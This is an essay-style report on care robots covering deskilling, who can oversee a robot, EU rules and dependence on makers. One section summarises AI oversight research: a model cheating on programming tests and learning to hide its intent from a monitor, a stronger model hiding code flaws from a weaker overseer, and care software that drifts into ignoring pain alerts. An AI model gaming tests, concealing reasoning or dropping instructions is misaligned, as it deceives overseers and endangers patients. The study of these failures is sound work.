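In a published reply, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that some of the change may be "skill reallocation". Doctors who let software spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the software switched off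 and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. The Polish researchers answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after it was taken away. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate. However, some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations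 in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Perhaps unaided performance suffers while people switch between working with and without help, and recovers once they work only on their own. If so, people could do worse at tasks without their home robot when it spends part of each day charging.

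A Japanese study casts doubt on this explanation. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years, during which some examinations used detection software and others didn't. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without the software, and the others showed no significant change. But three more years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) notes that the team included developers of the software.

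It is uncertain whether detection software weakens doctors' unaided judgement, and even less certain whether a care robot would weaken Bruno's daughter's. She may be at greater risk than the doctors in one respect, because nobody counts how many of the robot's mistakes she misses.

### What carers say about losing skills

Healthcare workers distinguish between robots that add to a patient's abilities and robots that replace the workers' own. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), 298 people with experience in healthcare, about half living in the United States and the rest in Mexico or Chile, watched videos of four kinds of robot. Their comments on exoskeletons that help patients walk were mostly about patients regaining mobility and independence. When they discussed robots that measure vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, they often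 worried that staff would lose clinical skills.

One participant thought that such robots would make trainees and nurses "lazier", because hospitals might stop teaching them how to take vital signs. Another feared that staff would miss important signs that call for human judgement. These worries are examples of the second and third losses. Participants in both groups still gave the vital-signs robot an average ethical rating of about 6 out of 7. However, they were judging short videos, and the researchers recruited them because they worked in healthcare, not because they received care.

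People who receive care may see this differently. The older people and carers in Draper and Sorell's focus groups were uneasy about a robot withholding help to make Marie walk. But some family carers would welcome more pressure. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, describe research in which people caring for a relative with dementia wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make their relative do unwelcome things, such as exercise. Their emotional attachment made it hard to do this themselves.

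### Patience as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that carers can lose moral skills as well as practical ones. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she says that caring develops capacities such as empathy and reciprocity in the carer. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) extends the argument. If people acquire moral skills through practice, as Aristotle thought, machines that take over the practice could weaken those skills.

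Suppose Bruno is frightened of the bath. Over several months of bathing him, his daughter learns to recognise when his fear is about to turn into anger, and to stop talking and hum instead. A lifting manual wouldn't teach her this. If a robot had bathed him from the start, she might have had a pleasant hour with her father each evening but never learned how to calm him. She would also be worse at judging whether the robot treats him kindly, because she wouldn't know what his fear looks like before he shouts.

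Still, Vallor doesn't reject care robots. She accepts that exhausted people can't care well, and that a robot could give them the rest they need to keep caring. Someone who lifts a parent six times a night may learn resentment rather than patience. It seems to matter which tasks the robot takes. Bruno's daughter would lose little by giving up the laundry, but if she gave up every task in which he might be difficult, she would have few chances to learn to treat him well when he is.

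### The case for letting skills go

People give up skills all the time, usually without regret. Few drivers can shoe a horse, and most people who own a washing machine would be slow and clumsy with a washboard. They have used the time saved for other things, some of which require skills their grandparents lacked. Likewise, nobody has wronged Chen if Chen forgets how to iron.

A robot may also restore far more ability than it removes. In a feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, one man needed about 45 minutes to eat a piece of fruit with his own robot arm. This gave him practice, but with a more capable robot he could have eaten a meal and spent the rest of the time with the people at the table. Gerben DeJong made a similar point in *Independent Living* (1979), where he considered a person who dresses in 15 minutes with help and then goes to work more independent than one who takes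 two hours to dress alone and stays at home.

Forcing effort on someone can be wrong. A therapist may ask a patient to struggle with a button for an agreed half hour, but a robot that makes a tired woman struggle with every button, every morning, turns her daily life at home into therapy. In some illnesses, overexertion does lasting harm. Baltes herself came to see that dependence could be useful, because people who accept help with dressing can save their strength for something they enjoy more.

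These points rule out any general duty to keep people practising, but they are less convincing about losses nobody chose. Chen decided to stop ironing, but a stroke patient who slacks hasn't decided to give up using the arm. The washing machine is a poor comparison for the third loss, because anyone can see whether a shirt is clean, while someone who can no longer judge what the robot does may not know there is anything to regret.

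### Which abilities matter

The capabilities approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is one way to separate important losses from trivial ones. In this approach, unlike in the term "capability gap", a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that a person has reason to value. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person who fasts could have eaten.

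On this view, Ana has the capability to eat when she likes if her robot arm will feed her, even though she can't lift a spoon. The opportunity has to be really hers, but she doesn't have to be able to eat unaided. For the same reason, Chen's ironing hardly counts. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, affiliation, practical reason and control over one's environment, so there is a strong case for protecting Bruno's walking, his daughter's ability to calm him and Ana's ability to direct her own care.

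Nussbaum holds that the aim for adults should generally be to give them opportunities, which they may then choose whether to use. This counts against forcing Bruno to walk. But some opportunities last only if people use them. If Bruno stays in his chair every day this year, he won't be able to walk next year, even if he wants to. Nussbaum's approach can't settle whether resting now is worth that loss, but it does show that he needs to know about the loss before he decides, and why a robot should ask him before letting it happen.

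Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit add in *Disadvantage* (2007) that some achievements are "fertile", meaning that they help to secure others. Being able to judge the help one receives is probably one of them. If Ana can tell when a lift is going badly, she can protect her hip, correct a nurse and decide whether to keep the robot. Losing that ability would put all of these at risk, whereas losing the ability to do a particular chore usually affects only that chore.

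A robot could therefore ask its user which abilities to preserve and gradually reduce its help only with those. Bruno might want to keep making tea but be glad never to fasten a button again, and on a bad day he could have full help with everything. Ana might give a nurse spoken directions for one lift a week. She could also try to name the correct tablet box each evening before the robot does, which takes a few seconds. To improve, she would need to find out which of her answers were wrong, preferably from the pharmacist rather than the robot.

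## Who can check the robot when its user cannot

Naming the right box each evening might keep Ana good at spotting the robot's mistakes, but practice won't restore Bruno's memory. If he can't tell whether the robot has given him the right tablets, someone or something else has to check them.

### Four conditions

Overseeing a robot means being able to learn what it is doing, judge whether that is right, and stop or correct it in time. This takes:

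- access to what the robot does, and to what it fails to do
- the competence to judge it
- enough time to act before the harm happens
- the power to stop the robot or correct it

An overseer needs all four. A neighbour might see through the window that the robot is handing Bruno the wrong box, but can't help him if the door is locked.

Ana has the competence to judge most of what the robot does to her body, since nobody knows better whether her hip hurts. But she usually lacks time, because the arm moves faster than she can speak. She has the power to stop it only if someone has given her a switch she can work from bed. Her access to what is happening around her is also limited, and she once misjudged from her pillow where the glass stood.

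Bruno has the time and power to check the robot, because he is in the room and it waits for his answer and accepts a refusal. But he lacks the competence, since he can't say whether he has already taken tonight's tablets, and tomorrow he may not remember what the robot did today. If it skipped his lunch every Thursday, he wouldn't notice the pattern.

Chen could easily check the robot's ironing but is at the office while the robot does it. Chen gave up access on purpose, because a robot that needed watching would save no time. When the robot fills in Chen's tax return, Chen can read every line but lacks the competence to tell whether it is right.

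A better switch would help Ana but not Bruno. A log of the robot's actions would help Chen with the chores, but Bruno couldn't make much use of it.

### When checking is easier than doing

Bruno's daughter can check some work that she couldn't have done herself. She couldn't work out which of his medicines are safe together, but she can compare a filled pillbox with the pharmacist's list in a minute.

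Another option is to check a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. Before a robot lifts Ana, separate software could simulate the planned movement and reject it if it would press too hard on her hip. The engineer who sets the pressure limit doesn't have to know how to plan a lift.

This is the main reason to hope that a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable robot, but it doesn't work for many care tasks.

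The harm may appear late, as with Bruno's badly stretched shoulder. If the robot leaves Ana on one side for too long at night, pressure damage deep in the tissue can take two or three days to show on her skin, and by then the robot will have repeated the mistake several times.

The goal may also be personal. An inspector can confirm that the robot got Bruno to his lunch club on time, but whether Bruno should have gone depends on whether he still enjoys it. To judge that, the inspector has to know Bruno or ask him.

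The robot may not get a second attempt. Chen can wash a shirt again, but if food goes down Ana's windpipe, it's too late to inspect the result. The check has to come beforehand, and a plan tested in simulation can still fail if the simulation is inaccurate, as the AIREC robot's failed replays showed.

Omissions are even harder to check. Bruno's daughter can find a wrong tablet, but if the robot never passes on a phone message from Bruno's brother, she would notice only if she already knew about the call.

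### Relatives, carers, operators and auditors

Several people could take over the checking, and so could another AI system, but each would probably fall short somewhere:

| Checker | Access | Competence | Time to act | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | visits, perhaps a camera | knows the person, seldom the robot | only when present | good when present |
| Professional carer | visits or shifts | knows care, may lose practice | only when present | good when present |
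| Remote operator | the robot's cameras | knows the robot, seldom the person | if free and connected | strong |
| Auditor | records from many homes | good at measuring error rates | none | can demand changes later |
| Another AI system | continuous | uncertain | good | whatever its makers give it |

The remote operator seems most useful in an emergency, but that depends on how many robots each operator looks after. Suppose one operator has ten robots, and each needs three minutes of help an hour. If Bruno's robot gets stuck halfway through a lift, there is about a 45% chance that the operator is busy, because the other nine robots take up 27 minutes of every hour. The operator also usually works for the maker, which may not want to be told that its robot should be switched off.

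Having several checkers helps. An operator can stop a lift, a daughter can say what Bruno likes, and an auditor can find a fault that shows up in only one of a thousand homes. But each may assume that another is watching, so somebody has to decide who checks what.

Better access also reduces privacy. A camera that lets the daughter check how the robot baths Bruno lets her see him in the bath. He may mind this a great deal, or he may forget the camera is there and so be unable to object to it.

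### Partners, not substitutes

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni are optimistic in *The Ethics of Robotic Caregivers* (2017). They write mainly about programs that display emotion while giving care. Many of these programs have no body, but most of the argument also applies to robots.

The Etzionis think that many ethical objections come from imagining the machine as a substitute for a human carer. A child might break a leg, so nobody should leave one alone with a robot nanny. A robot working as a carer's partner would call a person in such an emergency and otherwise do what it does best. They would have machines remember which medicines a patient has taken and how they interact, while people provide touch and listen for what the patient leaves unsaid.

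They also object to comparing robots with an ideal carer. By their figures, an incandescent bulb turns about 2% of its power into light and a fluorescent one 6% to 8%. Both are far less efficient than a perfect bulb, but the useful comparison is between bulbs people can buy. Likewise, they would tolerate wide use of AI carers as long as these are no worse at their specific tasks than the human carers available. They point out that human nannies can also be authoritarian or invade a child's privacy.

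The comparison with available human care is fair up to a point, but care homes can change how much of that care they provide. A robot may well be no worse than one exhausted night nurse looking after 40 residents, but the care home chose to employ only one nurse. The Sharkeys warned that treating robots as better than nothing could lead to their spread in places that need more staff.

The comparison also ignores how easily people notice mistakes. Suppose a nurse makes three mistakes a month and the family notices all of them, while a robot makes two and nobody notices either. The robot does better this month, but the nurse can learn from her mistakes. The robot may repeat its mistakes for years because nobody knows to correct them.

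Stokes and Palmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing*, accept partnership between nurses and robots but reject dividing the work by relative competence. They imagine a hospital with no human nurses, where robots make impeccable diagnoses, meals arrive before patients ask for them, and the safety record is better than people ever achieved. They expect most readers to feel that something is missing, though nothing is missing if nursing is just a list of tasks. They see no reason why machines won't eventually do every one of those tasks better than people. Software can already detect facial expressions that last a thirtieth of a second, so people may not remain better even at noticing what patients leave unsaid.

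They think the hospital lacks caring, which requires a reciprocal relationship between moral agents. They therefore consider how closely each task is tied to caring. Direct care involves interaction with the patient, and fundamental care covers needs such as food, washing, sleep, dignity and relief from pain. They want a human carer to be present by default for tasks that are both direct and fundamental. A robot may lift the spoon to Ana's mouth, but a person should keep her company while she eats. Robots can take over fetching supplies completely, which gives nurses more time with patients.

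Stokes and Palmer call the principle they reject "comparative advantage", which is slightly misleading. In economics, a nurse who is worse than a robot at everything still has a comparative advantage at something, as long as the robot's time is limited. But the Etzionis' test is whether the robot is worse than the people available, and under that test a robot that was no worse at any task could indeed replace every nurse.

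Stokes and Palmer want a person in the room for the sake of caring, but their rule would also provide a witness when a robot's mistake could injure someone. That witness may not be an effective overseer, because the companion is there to talk, and conversation may distract people from a feeding arm. Stokes and Palmer also allow exceptions for patients who prefer to be alone with the machine and for times when staff are short. The exception for preference seems right, since Ana may want to eat some meals by herself. The exception for staffing could apply so often that the rule has little effect, since a shortage of staff is often why a care home wants robots.

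### AI systems that supervise AI carers

If there aren't enough people to do the checking, another AI system could do some of it. The Etzionis proposed this because care software that learns from experience can drift from its instructions. In their example, a program is instructed to alert a nurse when a patient complains of pain. Because patients complain often and nurses seldom respond, it learns that alerts are futile and stops sending them.

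The Etzionis asked several AI researchers whether a person could examine an AI system's algorithms without help and work out what had gone wrong, and all of them thought not. The Etzionis therefore called for "AI Guardians", programs built only to audit and question other programs. For example, a guardian could check whether a care robot had given a patient's information to someone with no right to it, and alert the family if it had.

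A guardian could read every log and react within milliseconds, but it is less certain to judge the robot's actions competently, particularly if it is less capable than the robot.

Research on language models gives some idea of what a weaker supervisor can do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model for cheating on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it had only the model's actions, and 95% when it also had the model's written reasoning. Access to a system's reasoning can therefore make up for much of a supervisor's lack of competence.

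However, this worked less well once the researchers used the monitor in training. When they penalised the model heavily for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing it. The maker of a care robot could cause the same problem by accident if it retrained the robot whenever the guardian complained, because the robot might learn to avoid complaints rather than mistakes.

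The results are worse when the stronger system is trying to win. For *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tested models of different strengths against each other in four games. In one, a model hides a security flaw in code and its overseer has to find it. They then estimated how well oversight would work through a chain in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. They assumed a total gap of 400 points on a chess-like rating scale, where a player with that lead would score about 10 of every 11 points. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, but only 10.0% for the code game, 13.5% for a game of hidden identities and 9.4% for a war game.

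A robot that misreads a label isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a guardian should catch honest mistakes more often than deliberate deception. But it will still miss mistakes it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

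Shared errors limit how much it helps to add more supervisors. Suppose that 5% of the robot's mistakes are invisible to every guardian, because all of them learned from similar data, and that each guardian independently misses 10% of the rest. With n guardians,

share of mistakes missed = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

One guardian misses 14.5% of the mistakes, two miss about 6%, and three miss about 5.1%. Adding more guardians never brings the miss rate below 5%. In the earlier tablet-box example, consulting the pharmacist stopped helping for the same reason once a box could mislead both Ana and the robot.

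The Etzionis admit they have no new answer to the old question of who checks the guardian, and they recommend an easy-to-find off switch for both the robot and its guardian. Going by the formula, it should also help to add checkers that fail in different ways. A scale under the pillbox uses no medical knowledge, but it would show if a compartment weighed the same after Bruno had supposedly emptied it. A pharmacist could also open a few pillboxes at random, including ones the guardian has approved. This wouldn't catch most errors, but it would give some idea of how many the guardian misses.

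### When asking the user to check cancels the help

Bruno's dementia is advanced enough that nobody would rely on him to check his own tablets. The case is harder for people with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory or reasoning has declined noticeably but who mostly run their own lives and can check some things. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) explains why asking them to do these checks may defeat the assistant's purpose.

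In one example, a woman in her seventies visits her doctor, who suspects diabetes and says she may need to see an eye specialist. The doctor has urged her at earlier visits to see a dietitian, and now brings up sweets again. The woman asks what she has to lose, and so agrees to see the dietitian, although neither of them has used the word "dietitian" at this visit. An assistant that summarised the conversation literally would record the eye specialist but miss the dietitian.

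London and colleagues add a scheduling problem. The woman arranges to have breakfast with her daughter on the morning of an appointment that requires fasting. An ordinary calendar wouldn't flag the clash, because the times don't overlap.

The best language models of 2026 would probably handle both examples, at least if they had access to the earlier conversations. But they will still miss some things, and it will be hard for anyone to find out when they do.

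The assistant could ask the woman to confirm everything. But if it saves her 40 minutes a day and each question takes two minutes, 20 questions use up all the time it saves. It could ask only when it is unsure, but an assistant that hasn't detected a promise has no reason to ask about one. It could keep a recording, but she would have to realise there was something to look for. Its makers could teach her what it tends to miss, but she would then have to listen for those things while taking in the news that she may have diabetes. All of these remedies rely on the abilities she wanted the assistant to support.

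London and colleagues conclude that more help isn't always better, and that it may be better to leave complex tasks to the user until an assistant is highly reliable. They think the required reliability should depend on what is at stake. This seems sensible, but it does little for users who can't manage those tasks either.

In some cases it is better to ask someone else. The doctor's surgery could send the woman's assistant a short list of what she agreed to. The surgery already has the information, so she gives up little privacy, and she doesn't have to remember anything. This wouldn't work for a promise she made to a friend over coffee, unless she was happy for the assistant to ask the friend.

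### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to override or stop it. These requirements cover access, competence and power fairly directly, but time only by implication.

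The article doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it and changed which products it covers. For care robots, the position now seems to be roughly this:

| Robot or function | Source of the oversight rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in a companion robot | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Robot that is a high-risk medical device | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
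| Other robot with high-risk AI, as machinery | Machinery Regulation, once amended | by 2 August 2028 |
| Software used only for convenience | no high-risk rules for safety components | none |

Oddly, a companion robot's ability to read faces may therefore come under Article 14 before another robot's ability to lift people does.

Most home robots that aren't medical devices would probably count as machinery. Article 14 would have applied directly to their high-risk AI, but the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which is accurate if the Commission writes the new rules well and on time. For medical devices, the Commission may also limit some of the AI Act's requirements where other EU law already gives equal protection.

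The exemption for convenience doesn't cover software whose failure would endanger someone's health, which still counts as a safety component. A reminder to water the plants is a convenience, but a reminder to take heart tablets arguably isn't, at least for someone like Bruno who depends on it.

Article 14 assumes that someone can judge the system. That is reasonable in a care home, because the organisation using a high-risk system must assign competent, trained people to oversee it. Even there, the 2026 regulation weakened the general duty to educate staff about AI, so organisations must support their staff's understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

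In a private home, the assumption may be false. The Act requires the "deployer" to assign overseers, but the definition in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither Chen nor Bruno's daughter is a deployer, so if they buy the robot themselves, nobody has to appoint an overseer.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to let a supervisor see from a distance what the machine is doing, receive warnings of danger, and stop it or move it to a safe position. This gives the supervisor access, time and power, but it is unclear how far the rule extends to household robots. The supervisor's job is also limited to preventing accidents, and someone who can tell that the robot is about to hit a table may not know whether Bruno wants to go to his lunch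 club.

The international safety standard for such robots, ISO 13482, depends least on an overseer. The current edition, from 2014, covers "personal care robots". Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 and excludes medical applications. Under the 2014 standard, designers should remove hazards where they can, add protective measures where they can't, and warn users about the remaining risks. A limit on the robot's grip force protects Bruno whether or not he understands it, but warnings help only someone who can understand and remember them. Nor can anyone tell from a force limit whether the robot should be holding him at all.

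These rules leave a gap in homes where the user can't judge the robot and nobody else is required to. London and colleagues suggest one way to fill it. Doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests before their own, partly because patients can't judge medical work for themselves. London and colleagues argue that those who provide assistants to people in a similarly vulnerable position have the same duty. For example, a maker with this duty couldn't restrict Bruno's shopping to companies that pay the maker.

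To enforce the duty, someone would still have to find out when a maker had broken it. Just as doctors answer to professional bodies and courts, the maker of Bruno's robot would have to answer to an auditor who can read the robot's records and whom the maker can't dismiss.

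## Dependence on a robot that means well

Suppose an independent auditor checks the records of Ana's robot every year and finds no problems. The robot does what she asks, handles her gently, gives her the information it has and has never overridden her. Its maker keeps every promise. Ana has no complaints, but if the maker decided to withdraw the robot next week, she couldn't drink, wash or get out of bed.

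That might be only a future risk to her, like the risk of a fire. But some philosophers think it makes her less free now, even if the maker never changes its mind.

### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues, against a common view, that people can be unfree even when nobody stops them from doing what they want. His example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him go where he likes. The slave does as he likes only because his master allows it, and he has good reason to watch his master's moods and not ask for much.

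Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the other person's interests as that person sees them.

People can also interfere without dominating. A court that fines Chen for dumping rubbish interferes with Chen but doesn't dominate, because it applies laws that citizens can contest and change. Similarly, if Ana set a rule that her robot must not carry tea over her bed, and she can cancel that rule, the robot doesn't dominate her by refusing to do it.

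Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Suppose Ana writes a bad review of her robot and then deletes it because she worries the company might delay her next repair. The company has done nothing to her, but she is behaving like the slave who watches his master's moods.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to superintelligent machines, which would far exceed people in almost every kind of thinking. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that such machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many researchers have since asked how to make sure that the machines are friendly. Sparrow's argument that friendliness wouldn't be enough runs roughly like this:

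1. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, whether or not it ever does.
3. A superintelligent machine could interfere in our choices, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
4. Its interference would be arbitrary, because only its own goodwill would make it respect our interests.
5. So even a friendly superintelligent machine would dominate us, and we would not be free.

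If there is a real risk of creating such a machine, Sparrow concludes, we should reconsider whether to do research on AI at all.

Sparrow argues that a friendly machine would leave us unfree even if it interfered only for our good or asked us first, just as a benevolent dictator would. A government that listens to its citizens leaves them free only if they can also remove it when it stops listening. He accepts that a machine that *could not* act against our interests might leave us free, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent might also lock in a mistaken idea of what our interests are.

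Luck (2024) objects in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same premises would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has to give up a premise, and Luck gives up the assumption that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a corrupted humanity setting out to destroy every alien civilisation. A machine that could prevent this would dominate humanity, but the future would be better with that machine.

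Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who thinks parents should dominate their children as little as possible. But she thinks removing parents' unchecked power entirely would deprive children of some of the care and intimacy they need.

These examples show that domination can be worth accepting, but it can still be a real loss. In these examples, nobody can have the benefit unless someone holds the power. But Ana could have a robot arm that feeds her without the company being able to switch it off remotely, and she is unlikely to do serious harm with it.

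Sparrow's third premise doesn't hold for home robots in general, because a determined relative with a screwdriver could disable any robot on sale in 2026. But Ana can't hold a screwdriver, so a robot could be beyond her control without being superintelligent.

### A tool with several hands on it

A jammed door could also trap Ana, but nobody would say the door dominates her. On Pettit's definition, arbitrary power depends on someone's will or judgement, and a robot may not have a will. If it doesn't, Ana's robot can't dominate her, however strong it is.

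Bryson takes roughly this view of robots in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she means owned servants that are not people. People design, make and operate robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, so people remain responsible for what robots do. Bryson thinks users could regard a robot as an extension of themselves if all its goals come from them. On this view, Ana depends on her robot arm only in the way other people depend on their own arms.

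Bryson seems right that a robot arm has no wishes of its own, but that leaves open whose wishes it serves. She writes that "we" determine a robot's goals, and in Ana's case "we" includes Ana, her insurer and a company she has never visited. *Robots in aged care* (Sparrow, 2015) argues that designers already exercise power over users when they decide which activities a robot will support. If the designers of Ana's arm never thought of painting, she can't paint with it, even though nobody decided to stop her.

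Some of Bryson's proposals would also change who has power. She wants robots' memories backed up continuously elsewhere, so that nobody hesitates to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. But the backup would put a record of Ana's days on a computer that someone else controls. Bryson also wants owners to have access to the robot's program as well as its more user-friendly controls. That would help Chen, but if Ana's insurer owns her arm, the insurer would get the access.

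At least four parties could have power over Ana's robot:

| Who | What they could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | change the software, keep recordings, shut down servers | a right to refuse updates, and software that runs without the servers |
| Insurer | ask for different settings, stop paying | notice, reasons and an appeal |
| Relative who set it up | change permissions, watch through the camera, send it back | an account that only Ana can open to others |
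| Remote operator | move the robot, see the room | entry only when Ana agrees |

A maker can also harm its users without meaning to. In December 2024 the American company Embodied told owners of Moxie, its talking robot for children, that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they relied on its servers. Running out of money isn't a form of domination, but the same reliance on servers would have let a thriving company switch the robots off whenever it liked.

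The limits in the table are a second reply to Sparrow. Lawyers and engineers can constrain a company, even if nobody can constrain a superintelligence. Some of the company's power is worth keeping, such as the power to quickly correct a fault that makes the arm grip too hard. Pettit's criterion is whether the person affected can effectively contest such decisions. An appeal that takes three months is of little use to someone who needs the robot's help to eat, so the robot would have to keep working during the appeal.

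### Everyone depends on someone

Care ethicists, who start from relationships of care rather than from contracts between equals, might think Pettit's ideal suits only healthy adults. In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that dependence is a normal part of human life. Everyone begins as a helpless baby, and most people are ill or frail at some point. Unequal power is unavoidable when one person depends on another, but Kittay considers it domination only when the stronger party uses it against the other's interests and without moral justification. On her account, nobody dominates Ana as long as her robot and its maker treat her well.

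Kittay is right that needing help is neither shameful nor unusual, but Pettit objects to unchecked power rather than to dependence. Ana also depends on her nurse, but an employer, a professional register and the criminal law limit the nurse's power. A good carer usually grows attached to the person as well, which restrains the carer in ways no contract could. The robot feels no such attachment, and the people who control it may never meet her.

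A robot can also make Ana depend on one company instead of several people. Suppose a nurse gets her up, a neighbour brings lunch and friends feed her on Fridays. If one of them stops coming, the others can fill in for a while. If a robot takes over all these tasks, she needs fewer people, but the company that provides it has as much power over her as all of them had together.

People who can manage without help may end up in a similar position. In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), Coeckelbergh argues that the main problem is that we remain masters of our machines, not that they will enslave us, as people have long feared. He draws on a story in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, in which a master lives off a slave's work and comes to depend on it, while the slave learns by working on the world. He argues that automation threatens to make people "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters".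 In his view, repairing a machine restores the contact with the world that people lose through automation, but supervising one doesn't.

Owning a robot doesn't prevent dependence on it. Chen owns the household robot and gives it orders all day, as Bryson recommends, but after ten years Chen may be unable to cook dinner when the robot breaks down.

Coeckelbergh also questions the whole comparison with masters and slaves, though he thinks it draws attention to power between people. The point about power seems the more useful lesson for Chen. Hegel's slave could refuse to work, whereas the company behind Chen's robot, not the robot itself, could decide to withdraw its labour.

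### Counting what a person can bring about

Some computer scientists have tried to measure how much influence people have over what happens to them. Their measure, *empowerment*, is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow:

empowerment = maximum of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions A are known. The difference measures how much the actions determine the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions.

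In a perfectly predictable world, the person's actions determine the resulting state, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when she is equally likely to bring about each state she can reach, so her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those states. If Ana can get the robot to bring any one of eight things, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she can choose between only two, she has 1 bit, and if it brings water whatever she says, she has none.

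Empowerment appeals to designers as a measure because a robot can increase it without knowing what the person wants. A robot that isn't sure whether Ana is about to ask for her glass or her phone could move the table so that it can quickly reach both. Several teams have trained software assistants this way, usually with one person and one assistant.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their simulations, a user and a bystander each try to reach squares on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes in the way, and an assistant learns to help only the user. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities the assistant could have. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

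The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's powers and training. In one layout, the assistant settled on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved any box, but it left this one alone because freeing the bystander would never have helped the user.

The assistant's training mattered most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant trained to infer the user's goal and pursue it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for one trained to maximise the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to eliminate that noise.

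They also tried training the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where an assistant devoted to the user had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals.

A home is much more complex than a small grid, and the simulated people never adapted to the assistant. But something similar could happen in Bruno's kitchen, where a robot waiting by the kettle in case he wants tea might keep his daughter from reaching the sink. She never agreed to the robot, and its records would cover only how well it serves her father.

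Yang and colleagues use a variant of the measure that depends on how people actually behave instead of taking the maximum. Under this variant, if Ana always asks for tea, she has no empowerment over her drinks, even if she could have had seven others.

Neither version accounts for the problem of the kindly master. Suppose the maker could restrict Ana's robot to two of the eight things at any time, but never does. She can still get all eight, so she has 3 bits, the same as a user whose robot nobody can restrict. A 1% chance that the maker will restrict the robot lowers her expected empowerment only to 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 bits. Pettit would say that Ana is much less free than the other user, because her options depend on the maker's kindness.

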